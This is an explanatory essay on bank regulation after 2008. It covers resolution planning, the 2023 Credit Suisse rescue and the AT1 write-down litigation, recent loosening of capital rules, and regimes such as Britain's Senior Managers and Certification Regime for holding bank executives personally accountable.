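Another approach is to break up the largest banks or limit their size. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have capped the biggest banks relative to the economy. In 2016 the Minneapolis Fed proposed requiring large banks to hold capital equal to 23.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, rising to as much as 38 percent for any that the Treasury still considered systemically important. A bank could have avoided the higher requirement by shrinking, which the plan was meant to encourage.

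Bankers argue that large banks spread the cost of technology over more customers, serve multinational companies that need one bank in many countries, and can survive a slump in any one region. A break-up would lose some of these benefits, and it would help less if the pieces kept taking the same risks. Breaking up a bank makes most sense when its parts do different things and competitors could take over each of them. Separating a dominant payments business from the rest of a bank would leave a smaller company that was just as hard to replace.

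### What the Financial Stability Board found

The final evaluation, FSB (2021), concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that their benefits to society exceeded their costs. By the time of the 2020 report, most of the largest banks met their final TLAC requirements. Investors also demanded higher interest on debt that would take losses first in a bail-in, and the premium was larger at riskier banks, so they took the risk of loss at least partly seriously.

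There was less evidence about resolution itself. The FSB acknowledged in its final report that authorities had resolved few banks over the previous decade, so it relied on market prices, legal changes and remaining obstacles. According to the 2020 report, authorities had resolved only three systemically important banks in recent years, while public money still supported small and medium-sized banks, even in countries with well-developed resolution rules. Banks came through the first year of the pandemic, but with enormous government support for them and their borrowers. No giant global bank had yet gone through a bail-in, and when Credit Suisse failed two years later, the Swiss authorities did not use their prepared plan.

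### Loosening the rules in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since reduced several of these protections. In November 2025 they relaxed a leverage rule that requires the largest banks to hold capital against all their assets, however safe, because it had discouraged banks from trading government bonds. The Federal Reserve's staff estimated that the change would cut the holding companies' main capital requirements by less than 2 percent, but their long-term debt requirements by about 16 percent. The staff acknowledged that this could modestly reduce the resources available in a resolution. If the bank in the example replaced 2 of its 12 bail-in bonds with ordinary borrowing, a loss of 10 would leave it with 7 of new equity instead of 9.

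In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed lower surcharges as well. Its *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026) estimated that the surcharge change would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 3.8 percent, and that all the pending changes together would reduce them by 4.8 percent. The staff argued that surcharges had risen faster than the risks, partly because the formula did not adjust for economic growth. They also noted that large banks had more than doubled their capital since the crisis, so the cut would reverse only a small part of the increase. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the new capital rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

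One part of the March package is stricter. Banks below the top tier with more than $100 billion in assets would have to count unrealized losses on some of their bonds against their capital, which Silicon Valley Bank did not have to do before it failed in 2023. But other changes would more than offset the increase, so these banks' capital requirements would fall by 3 percent overall.

Regulators are cutting back living wills too. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed removing more than half of the required content from insured banks' plans and exempting 16 of the 48 banks that submit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The separate plans for whole banking groups remain in force, and regulators found no shortcomings in the latest ones from the eight largest American groups. In a May 2026 statement, Comptroller of the Currency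 Jonathan Gould (2026) said that the failure of such a bank would "almost certainly not" follow its plan. Chopra also doubted the plans, but wanted regulators to judge them more strictly, while Gould wanted fewer requirements. A plan can still be useful when events depart from it, if it gives officials accurate information about the bank and more than one way to act.

A 2025 British law lets the Bank of England recapitalize a failing small bank with money raised from the rest of the industry, which helps when the bank has few bail-in bonds. But that December, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's main capital requirements from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. EU negotiators agreed in June 2025 to extend resolution to more small and medium-sized banks and to make it easier to use industry-funded deposit insurance to pay for it. That would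 narrow the gap in the rules that let the two Venetian banks receive public money, though national governments will still be tempted to protect local savers.

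## Credit Suisse in 2023: a resolution plan prepared and not used

On Sunday, March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready to bail in Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. No government had come closer to using the post-2008 resolution rules on a global bank. That evening, the authorities instead announced its sale to UBS, the country's largest bank, using emergency laws and public guarantees.

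### A supervisor with little effect

Credit Suisse came through 2008 in better shape than UBS, which the Swiss government had to rescue. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee later blamed Credit Suisse's decline on years of mismanagement. According to its report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the bank paid more than 11 billion Swiss francs (CHF) in fines, settlements and damages between 2012 and 2022. Over the same years it lost CHF 32.3 billion and paid CHF 31.7 billion in bonuses. A franc was worth slightly more than a dollar in March 2023.

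Credit Suisse's scandals continued after its American guilty plea in 2014. One in 2016 concerned Mozambique, and in 2019 it emerged that the bank had spied on its own employees. In 2021 two of its business partners, the finance company Greensill and the investment firm Archegos, collapsed, and the bank's share price never recovered.

FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, looked into 42 suspected breaches by Credit Suisse between 2012 and 2022 and opened 11 enforcement proceedings. From 2018 to 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points requiring action, according to GRIP's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*. But it usually made its demands by letter, repeated some of them for years and very rarely issued a formal order. Dam and Koetter had found that warnings made no difference to German banks either.

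Swiss law requires a bank to guarantee proper business conduct. In a press release on its findings, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) regretted that FINMA had never withdrawn its recognition of that guarantee. The committee did not say why FINMA held back. One plausible reason is that such a severe step might have started the run FINMA wanted to prevent.

FINMA also made a concession that let Credit Suisse put off raising capital at a time when investors might still have provided it. In 2017 a coming change in accounting rules threatened to lower the reported value of the parent bank's stakes in its subsidiaries, because the bank would have to value each stake separately. FINMA let the bank leave the change out when it calculated its capital. FINMA expected this "regulatory filter" to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it was worth CHF 15.3 billion when it first applied at the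 end of 2019. Without the filter, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. FINMA (2024) said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter.

### The first run

In early October 2022 a journalist's tweet about the collapse of a large bank set off rumors about Credit Suisse. Customers and trading partners withdrew as much as CHF 15 billion a day, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), and deposits had fallen by about CHF 130 billion by December 22. The bank survived because it started with CHF 230 billion of cash and assets it could sell easily. It decided three times that autumn not to take emergency loans from the Swiss National Bank, partly because it would have had to disclose them and feared the stigma.

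Switzerland had no *public liquidity backstop*, an arrangement in which the central bank lends to a troubled bank and the government guarantees the loan. The Financial Stability Board had recommended one in 2016, but the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, did not agree on an outline until 2022. That November it scheduled a special meeting and commissioned work on introducing the backstop by decree. The finance minister had the meeting canceled, partly because Credit Suisse worried about how the public would react. The parliamentary committee thinks a backstop already in place would have let the authorities restore confidence that autumn without emergency law.

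Officials used the winter to prepare. The central bank's chairman had sounded out UBS in October. In November FINMA and its American and British counterparts rehearsed valuing Credit Suisse for a bail-in, using live data. On December 29 FINMA told the bank to prepare for a sale, and within weeks it had a list of four possible buyers. Officials also began estimating how much economic damage each option would do, but they had not finished when the second run began.

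### Five days in March

By Wednesday, March 15, Silicon Valley Bank had failed and Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report. That morning the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, Credit Suisse's largest shareholder, said his bank would not invest any more. Swiss officials met at noon and decided they needed a solution by Sunday evening, before markets reopened. At four UBS gave them a one-page list of conditions for a takeover. FINMA and the central bank announced that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements, and at about nine Credit Suisse asked for emergency loans.

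On Thursday the authorities told UBS that they could not meet all of its conditions. The hardest to meet were loans without collateral, a government guarantee against losses and long-term relief from capital rules. That afternoon the Federal Council issued a decree creating the backstop it had put off in November. The decree took effect at 7 p.m., but the government did not publish it until Sunday.

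Investors were already expecting heavy losses. Credit Suisse had issued about CHF 16 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, the layer of debt just above shareholders' equity. These resembled the contingent convertibles in the earlier bail-in example, except that they could only be written down, not converted into shares. On Friday their total market value was about CHF 5 billion.

On Saturday morning the foreign authorities received near-final documents for a resolution. On Sunday the two banks agreed to merge, and another emergency decree removed their shareholders' right to vote on the deal. The main sums were:

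| Measure | Amount | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| UBS shares for Credit Suisse's shareholders | CHF 3 billion | The takeover closed on June 12, 2023 |
| Ordinary emergency loans and short-term facilities | CHF 50 billion | Not enough to stop the run |
| Central bank loans without collateral, with priority in bankruptcy | Up to CHF 100 billion | Repaid by August 2023 |
| Central bank loans guaranteed by the government | Up to CHF 100 billion | Repaid by the end of May 2023 |
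| Government guarantee against losses on certain assets | CHF 9 billion, after UBS had lost the first CHF 5 billion | UBS ended it in August 2023 |
| AT1 bonds written down to zero | About CHF 16 billion | Bondholders sued |

UBS had therefore obtained a loss guarantee and uncollateralized loans, two of the three conditions that had troubled officials on Thursday. If the guaranteed assets had lost CHF 10 billion, UBS and the government would have paid 5 billion each. The government ended up paying nothing, but taxpayers had carried a risk that the final accounts do not show, as they had in the American rescues of 2008.

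### Why the plan stayed in the drawer

The resolution plan would have wiped out the shareholders and the AT1 bondholders, replaced the managers and converted more than CHF 50 billion of bail-in bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with equity equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times its ratio at the end of 2022. It would also have had access to CHF 100 billion through the new backstop.

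That is a large amount of capital, but Credit Suisse was failing because customers no longer trusted it. Its reported capital had stayed above the minimum throughout the run. At the fastest rate of withdrawals in October, CHF 100 billion would have lasted about a week. The authorities doubted that customers would accept a recapitalized Credit Suisse on its own, whereas with a takeover customers would know immediately who would be running the bank.

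Officials also feared that imposing such large losses on bondholders, days after several American banks had failed, would spread the panic to other banks. A smaller bail-in might have been enough to reopen Credit Suisse, but the new capital could have run out if its business had kept shrinking, leaving bankruptcy as the only option.

American law was another risk to the bail-in, though not an absolute obstacle. Investors in the United States held a significant share of the bail-in bonds, and exchanging those bonds for shares would have counted as a sale of securities, so Credit Suisse would have had to register the new shares with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so the bank would have had to rely on its own lawyers. It would also have had to give investors accurate information about its finances after the bail-in, which SEC staff thought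 would be difficult to compile over a weekend. FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to comply with the law, and the other authorities understood that FINMA could carry it out in time.

Karin Keller-Sutter, who had become finance minister in January, gave a more political reason. She was unwilling to have Switzerland experiment by being the first country to close a global bank (BusinessLIVE, 2023). Switzerland would have suffered much of the damage if the bail-in had gone wrong, while other countries would have received most of the main benefit, which was proof that a bail-in works. In the earlier formula, the gain from deterrence was small because Switzerland had only one other global bank to deter.

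### Would it have worked?

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the authorities could have carried out the resolution. FINMA had valued the bank twice and drafted the legal orders, and foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to support the resolution. As far as anyone knew, no small savers held the bail-in bonds, so Switzerland did not face the problem Italy had in 2015.

The board's review also casts doubt on the fear of a wider crisis. Representatives of 13 large investors said the market had expected a resolution and saw the failure as specific to Credit Suisse. A Swiss expert group had found that most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed thought the danger of a global crisis was much less serious than the central bank and the finance ministry did. But these people spoke after the panic had passed, and none of them would have had to answer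 for a mistake.

The Financial Stability Board was also judging rules it had written, in consultation with the authorities involved. It has strong evidence that the plan was ready but much less that customers would have stayed on Monday morning, and it concedes that the effect of a bail-in on markets is hard to assess afterward. FINMA's own assessment had the same limitation, because it measured the bank's preparations and not whether officials would dare to use them. According to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023), a report that FINMA published five weeks after the rescue showed that Credit Suisse had earned full marks for resolution planning a few months before it.

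The authorities could have put Credit Suisse into resolution, wiped out its shareholders and AT1 bondholders, imposed some losses on the bail-in bondholders and then transferred the bank to UBS. UBS would still have been in charge by Monday. The government would probably still have had to provide the same liquidity support and issue a decree to override UBS's shareholders. But the authorities had never prepared to sell a global bank within a resolution, because they considered such banks too large and complex.

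### Who took the losses

In the sale, Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion, a little over 40 percent of the bank's market value on Friday. The AT1 bondholders received nothing, as they would have in the planned resolution, but they object that shareholders, who ranked below them, were paid. If the CHF 3 billion had gone to the bondholders instead, they would have recovered about 18 percent of their money. Authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union issued statements to reassure investors in other banks' AT1 bonds.

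The holders of the bail-in bonds did best. The bonds were meant to absorb losses, but their holders lost nothing because UBS took over the debt. Investors in other banks' bail-in bonds could conclude that they too would be safe if the authorities found a buyer for the bank.

The finance ministry also canceled or cut the bonuses of the bank's top three levels of management. In October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that this was lawful (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). According to Swissinfo, FINMA brought eight proceedings against staff but banned no one. Switzerland has since planned tougher rules on managers' responsibility.

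### The bondholders go to court

About 3,000 AT1 bondholders appealed against the write-down, and on October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for them in the first case. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) explains that the bond contracts allowed a write-down only after a "viability event". FINMA argued that the government's support for the bank was such an event. The judges disagreed, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the support had provided cash, not capital.

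FINMA had also relied on an emergency provision that the Federal Council adopted on the day of the sale. The court found the provision unconstitutional, partly because it violated property rights and exceeded the Council's emergency powers. The court revoked FINMA's order but did not decide whether to restore the bonds. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025) left open whether the ruling would leave UBS owing billions.

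FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the lower court suspended the other cases until that appeal is over. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). That article, a commentary on the bonus ruling, presents the ruling as encouraging for the government because the Supreme Court criticized the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. The government also won in July 2026, when an American appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders, holding that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant (Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026)). *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes another ruling, which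 upheld the use of emergency powers during the rescue. None of these rulings settles whether FINMA could lawfully cancel the bonds.

A victory for the bondholders could make governments more willing to use resolution. Officials would know that if they improvised losses over a weekend, a court might reverse their decision years later, whereas a resolution law sets out in advance who will lose money and in what order.

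### Did the rules fail?

On the simplest reading, the rules failed their first serious test. Switzerland had prepared for years to impose a global bank's losses on its creditors, but in 2023 it protected most of them, paid the shareholders and relied on emergency decrees. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee credits the authorities with preventing a global financial crisis, but found that the Swiss rules were not designed for a crisis of confidence.

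The Financial Stability Board argues that the rules succeeded because they gave Switzerland a workable alternative to the sale. The price partly supports this. Credit Suisse's directors accepted CHF 3 billion for a bank whose market value had been more than twice that, which makes sense if they expected shareholders to get nothing otherwise. Having an alternative also gave officials a reason to refuse some of UBS's demands.

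The authorities might not have chosen resolution, though, if the merger talks had failed. FINMA told the Financial Stability Board that it would have gone ahead with the bail-in. The parliamentary committee, however, found that officials were also keeping temporary state ownership and a forced merger in reserve, and that it remains unclear which option they would have chosen. The threat of a forced merger could have persuaded Credit Suisse's directors just as well.

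The resolution plan probably strengthened the government's position in the negotiations. But it was meant to let officials impose losses on creditors when every other option looked bad, and in March 2023 they preferred a takeover by UBS.

### UBS without a rival

That choice will be much harder to repeat. UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank, and it is far larger relative to the national economy than big banks elsewhere. If it failed, no Swiss competitor could buy it.

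The government wants to make that failure less likely by changing how UBS finances its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at 100, backs it with 60 of its own equity and borrows the other 40. If the subsidiary loses half its value, the parent loses 50 of equity but had set aside only 30 against that half. The other 20 comes out of the equity protecting the rest of its business. With 90 percent backing, the shortfall would be 5. With full backing, there would be no shortfall, and the parent could sell or close the subsidiary in a crisis without weakening the Swiss bank.

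Keller-Sutter still insisted on full backing in June 2026, as Swissinfo's *UBS* (2026) reported. On September 23 the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, chose 90 percent instead (Siegert, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*, 2026). UBS estimates this would add about $16 billion to its main banking company's capital requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*.

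UBS has opposed the plan, and the Swiss Bankers Association warned of consequences far beyond the bank, as *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026) reports. These warnings may be right, but like the ones Breuer heard about indictments, they come from the side that would bear the burden. Foy (2026), in *'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?*, describes options for the bank that range from retaining billions more in capital to shrinking its foreign business. A smaller foreign business would make UBS easier to resolve.

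On November 24, a committee of the National Council, the lower house, backed the 90 percent rule by 13 votes to 12 (Colliander, 2026, *Bakslag för UBS*). The full chamber still had to vote. *UBS stellt sich laut Bericht auf Niederlage im Kapitalstreit ein* (Pejakovic, 2026) cites a media report that UBS was by then preparing to lose the argument. The extra capital would give a future government more room to absorb losses. But if customers lost trust in UBS as they did in Credit Suisse, that government would have to choose between a foreign buyer, state ownership and the bail-in that Switzerland avoided in 2023.

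## Holding individual managers responsible

A government that is afraid to close UBS could still ban its chief executive from banking. The bank would open as usual the next morning, because someone else could take over the job. Since managers can usually be replaced even when their organization can't, many reformers want enforcers to punish the managers instead.

Such a threat is much easier to carry out. In the earlier example, a sanction that provided deterrence worth $2 billion a year was credible only if it cost bystanders less than $18 billion. If removing a chief executive would cost bystanders $100 million in delayed decisions, the enforcer would remove him even if this prevented only $12 million of harm a year. A company can also find a successor quickly. When Jes Staley resigned as chief executive of Barclays in November 2021, after an investigation by British regulators, the bank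 named his replacement the same day.

Punishing managers also puts the penalty on the people who ran the business. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and many of them may have bought their shares after the offense.

### Why nobody seems to have decided

Suppose a bank sells customers insurance they can never claim on. The board set a sales target, the head of retail banking divided it among the regions, and another department designed a bonus for reaching it. The compliance department warned a committee, which recorded the warning and asked for another report. Each manager can truthfully say someone else was in charge of the part that went wrong.

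In 2013 a British parliamentary commission blamed the lack of action against senior bankers on an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility", according to Mondaq (2022), a legal news site. The regulator at the time had punished only one executive over the collapse of HBOS, a large bank that taxpayers helped to rescue. It had also fined John Pottage, who ran UBS's wealth management business in Britain, £100,000 over weak controls. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2012 because the regulator had not proved that he had responded unreasonably to the problems.

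American law has a similar gap. Companies are easy to convict, but a manager is usually guilty only if he personally knew what was happening and intended it. Prosecutors can therefore have enough evidence to convict a bank but not anyone who runs it, and they may not dare to convict the bank. For example, they charged no individuals when they settled with HSBC in 2012.

### How the British regime works

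Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to most financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or head of risk. It must also write a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what that person is in charge of. Large firms keep a map of all these responsibilities so that someone is in charge of every important part of the business.

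The statement lets a regulator enforce a *duty of responsibility*. To punish a senior manager, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that he did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. It doesn't have to prove that he ordered the breach or knew about it. In the insurance example, the head of retail banking could not simply answer that the compliance department should have stopped the sales. He would have to point to something he did himself, such as checking whether customers could claim or pausing sales after the warning.

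Parliament wanted to presume senior managers guilty unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this presumption before it took effect, so the regulator still has to work out, often years later, what a careful manager would have done.

Some employees below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, could do significant harm. Regulators do not approve them, but their firms must certify every year that they are fit for the job. Conduct rules, including a duty to act with integrity, apply to nearly everyone at the firms.

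Britain also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through recklessness, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that a senior manager took a decision, or failed to stop one, while aware that it might bring down the bank. The manager's conduct must have fallen far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position, and the decision must have caused the failure. No one is known to have been prosecuted under this law. Banks usually fail for several reasons at once, so it would be hard to prove that one decision caused the failure. The law also counts a bank as having failed only if it becomes insolvent or the authorities use resolution powers on it. If the government buys shares early enough to prevent both, as it did with Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, the manager may have committed no crime.

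### Other countries

Under Ireland's version, which took effect for executives in July 2024, the Central Bank of Ireland can pursue a manager without first proving that the firm broke a rule.

Australia introduced its rules for large banks in 2018 and has since extended them to insurers and pension funds. Firms register their accountable executives but, unlike British regulators, Australian ones do not vet each appointment. The law relies more on pay cuts and disqualification than on fines. Firms must hold back at least 40 percent of an executive's variable pay for four years and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties.

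The Swiss government proposed a lighter regime after Credit Suisse failed. Banks would have to record who was responsible for which decisions, so that FINMA could trace misconduct to a person.

The United States has a much stricter rule, but it applies mainly to food, drugs and some environmental offenses. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, a manager can be guilty of a minor crime because he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation but did not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, over rodents that inspectors found in a Baltimore food warehouse. Park had passed an earlier warning to subordinates he considered dependable. The court held that he could escape liability only if he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

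Park was fined $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of Quality Egg, an Iowa producer, to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors did not claim that either man had known the eggs were contaminated. The doctrine means prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge, but it risks jailing an executive for a mistake made by someone far below him. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed criminal liability for negligent executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, but Congress did not pass the proposal.

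### Taking back pay

An employer can cancel a bonus it has promised but not yet paid, or demand the return of one it has already paid (*clawback*). Neither requires a criminal trial, and the sums can be much larger than a regulator's fine.

Wells Fargo's board canceled or took back about $69 million of former chief executive John Stumpf's pay over the bank's unauthorized accounts. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, lost about $67 million in the same way. Stumpf later accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination but avoided prison.

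Canceling a bonus is easier than recovering one, so it matters how long a bank holds the money before paying it. Suppose a manager earns a $1 million bonus at the end of each of five years from loans that go bad in the sixth. The bank pays $400,000 of each bonus immediately and holds the rest. If it holds the money for seven years, it can cancel all $3 million, leaving the manager with $2 million. If it holds the money for only four years, it has already released $600,000 by the time the loans go bad, and would have to ask for that money back and perhaps sue for it.

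British banks must be able to claw back senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years, or up to ten if an investigation is under way. But in October 2025 regulators cut the time banks must hold back these bonuses to four years, about half the previous period.

American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses from the previous three years if the bonuses were based on accounts that the companies later correct. The rule applies even to executives who did nothing wrong. It would not cover a banker who made reckless loans but recorded them honestly.

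Clawback can also change how managers pursue a bonus. Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their accounts less after voluntarily adopting clawback rules. But the companies relied more on other ways of reaching profit targets that do not lead to a correction of the accounts, such as cutting useful spending.

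### Jes Staley and TSB

The best-known British case concerned a letter that Barclays sent to the FCA in 2019. According to the FCA (2025), Jes Staley, then the bank's chief executive, approved the letter's claims that he did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had ended contact well before joining Barclays. Emails showed that Staley had called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends and that the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

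LexisNexis' *UK Upper Tribunal upholds FCA findings against ex-Barclays CEO Staley* (2025) notes that the FCA banned Staley from senior posts in finance, the first time it had banned the chief executive of a British bank. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and agreed that he had acted recklessly, but it reduced his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million because Barclays had since refused him deferred shares. After leaving Barclays, he had to give up pay that LexisNexis puts at £17.8 million, about 16 times the final fine.

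Regulators had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter, and he had kept his job. Both cases depended on what he personally did or approved, so the FCA did not have to find out who was responsible for a failure involving hundreds of people.

A failure at TSB, a medium-sized British bank, was a better test of that. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Some problems lasted until December. TSB had relied on a sister company to build and run the system, which relied on dozens of subcontractors.

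Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. The following April, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. He had accepted the supplier's written assurance that it was ready without adequately checking its basis. The case shows that a regulator can hold one manager responsible for a complicated failure. But the case took five years, Abarca's fine was less than 0.2 percent of the bank's, and he settled, so no tribunal examined how much checking would have been reasonable.

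### How often regulators act

Few investigations into senior managers end in a fine. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a 2024 reply to a freedom of information request, shows that the agency opened 12 such investigations in 2022, 11 in 2023 and one in 2024. It closed 32 over the same period, two of them after dropping the suspected breaches of the regime. Of the other 30, two led to a fine or public criticism and 28 ended without formal action.

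Part of the explanation may be that many cases were weak from the start. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted to a House of Lords committee that the agency had investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door", according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2024). The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee that he wanted only a third of cases to end without action.

The number of investigations is also small for the size of the industry. About 48,000 firms joined the regime in December 2019 alone, according to an earlier reply from the FCA. By July 2025 the agency had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules, according to the consultancy Ocorian. Firms must also report such breaches. City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low* says they reported 5,933 in 2024, of which only 31 involved senior managers. Senior managers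 are a small part of the workforce, which explains some of the difference, but firms may be reluctant to report the people who run them.

Larger fines cannot easily make up for a low chance of punishment. Suppose a manager could gain £500,000 by ignoring a problem, one in ten managers who do this face an investigation, and one investigation in 15 ends in a fine. The chance of a fine is then one in 150, so the fine would have to be more than £75 million to outweigh the gain. Managers probably worry more about dismissal or spending years under investigation, since both are more likely.

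### Bankers in Iceland and the United States

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within about a week in October 2008. Parliament created the office of special prosecutor to investigate them and gave it access to records that bank secrecy would normally have protected. Ólafur Hauksson, a police chief from a small town, took the job, and his office eventually employed about 100 people.

By late 2015 Icelandic courts had sentenced 26 people. In the most prominent case, the bank Kaupthing had announced that a Qatari investor was buying 5 percent of its shares, without disclosing that it had lent him the money. Kaupthing's former chief executive, its former chairman and two others received prison terms of four to five and a half years. The European Court of Human Rights later found some of the bankers' trials unfair because judges had ties to the banks.

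Iceland's banks were several times the size of its economy, too large for the government to rescue, so they had already failed when the trials began. Prosecutors therefore had no reason to fear that a conviction would start a run. They could also charge managers with abusing a position of trust, an offence that covers putting an employer's money at serious risk without authority and is in some ways easier to prove than fraud.

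American prosecutors convicted more than 800 people after the savings and loan crisis. After 2008 they convicted executives of some smaller lenders, including Lee Farkas, the chairman of a Florida mortgage company, who received 30 years. But only one Wall Street banker, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, went to prison for conduct closely linked to the crisis. He had hidden losses on mortgage securities and served a 30-month sentence.

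Collateral harm explains little of this difference. If prosecutors had been avoiding only cases that might bring down a bank, we would expect them to have charged more individual bankers. In a 2014 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff suggested that investigators had moved to terrorism cases and that prosecutors had become used to settling with companies instead of building cases against individuals from the bottom up. He did not claim to know that top executives had committed crimes. Intent was also hard to prove. In 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers who had reassured investors while expressing doubts in private emails.

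In 2015 the Justice Department announced that companies would get credit for cooperating only if they identified every individual involved in the misconduct. It relaxed this rule in 2018 and restored it in 2021. A company that has to name its own managers is a useful source of evidence, but its managers influence what it hands over.

### Whether managers behave better

Most firms that answered a PRA survey in 2020 said the regime had improved behavior. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that respondents to an earlier consultation also broadly agreed that the regime was effective. These answers are weak evidence, because managers subject to the regime have reasons to tell its enforcers that it works.

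Historical research gives a better idea of whether personal liability matters. *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), by Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, studies bankers in New England in the 1860s and 1870s, when a bank's failure could cost its managers much of their own wealth. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws passed. Banks run by men who married later, and so could protect more of their family's wealth, borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression that followed.

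The difference came from when bankers married, which has little to do with how well a bank is run, although those who married late may have differed in other ways. The study supports the idea that managers take less risk when they have more to lose. Dam and Koetter's finding about German banks also supports this, since dismissing managers and similar measures weakened the effect of an expected rescue. Neither result shows that a small chance of a modest fine would also reduce risk-taking.

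Britain's regime began covering banks in 2016, insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, so researchers could learn more by comparing similar businesses before and after it applied to them.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government and regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. Regulators confirmed the first changes in April 2026, and these were modest. The FCA (2026) removed overlapping certifications, which cut the number of certified roles by about 15 percent. It also raised by 30 percent many of the thresholds above which firms face stricter rules. Firms also got up to six months to tell regulators about changes to a manager's responsibilities. They must still keep a complete record, but regulators may have an outdated statement of those responsibilities when something goes wrong.

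The next phase, which regulators proposed on October 22, 2026, goes much further. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the proposal would cut firms' yearly compliance costs by an estimated £229.9 million, or 53 percent. Firms would still have to check that their employees are suitable. For some senior posts, they would notify regulators of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The changes depend on a bill in Parliament, and the FCA hopes to introduce them in the second half of 2027.

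Ending certification probably does little harm to accountability at the top. Firms told the UK government that annual recertification required thousands of assessments and that the certificate had become a formality (*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). A minority thought that certification encouraged responsibility below the senior managers and feared that standards would become less consistent without it.

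Replacing approval of senior managers with notification is riskier. Lawyers warned that it could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The FCA acknowledges that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. It cites senior managers' continuing accountability as a safeguard, but that accountability depends on sanctions the FCA has rarely imposed.

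### Scapegoats, paperwork and recruits

A written list of responsibilities can help a company choose a scapegoat. Directors might formally put a deputy in charge of a dangerous business while still making the important decisions themselves. The FCA tries to prevent this with guidance that gives each responsibility to the most senior person who manages that area. The problem remains when a chief executive sets a deadline and a specialist has to meet it. TSB's chief executive lost his job after the computer failure, but Abarca was the only person regulators fined. Some firms warned the government that cutting too many senior posts could leave the remaining managers with an unfair share of the responsibility.

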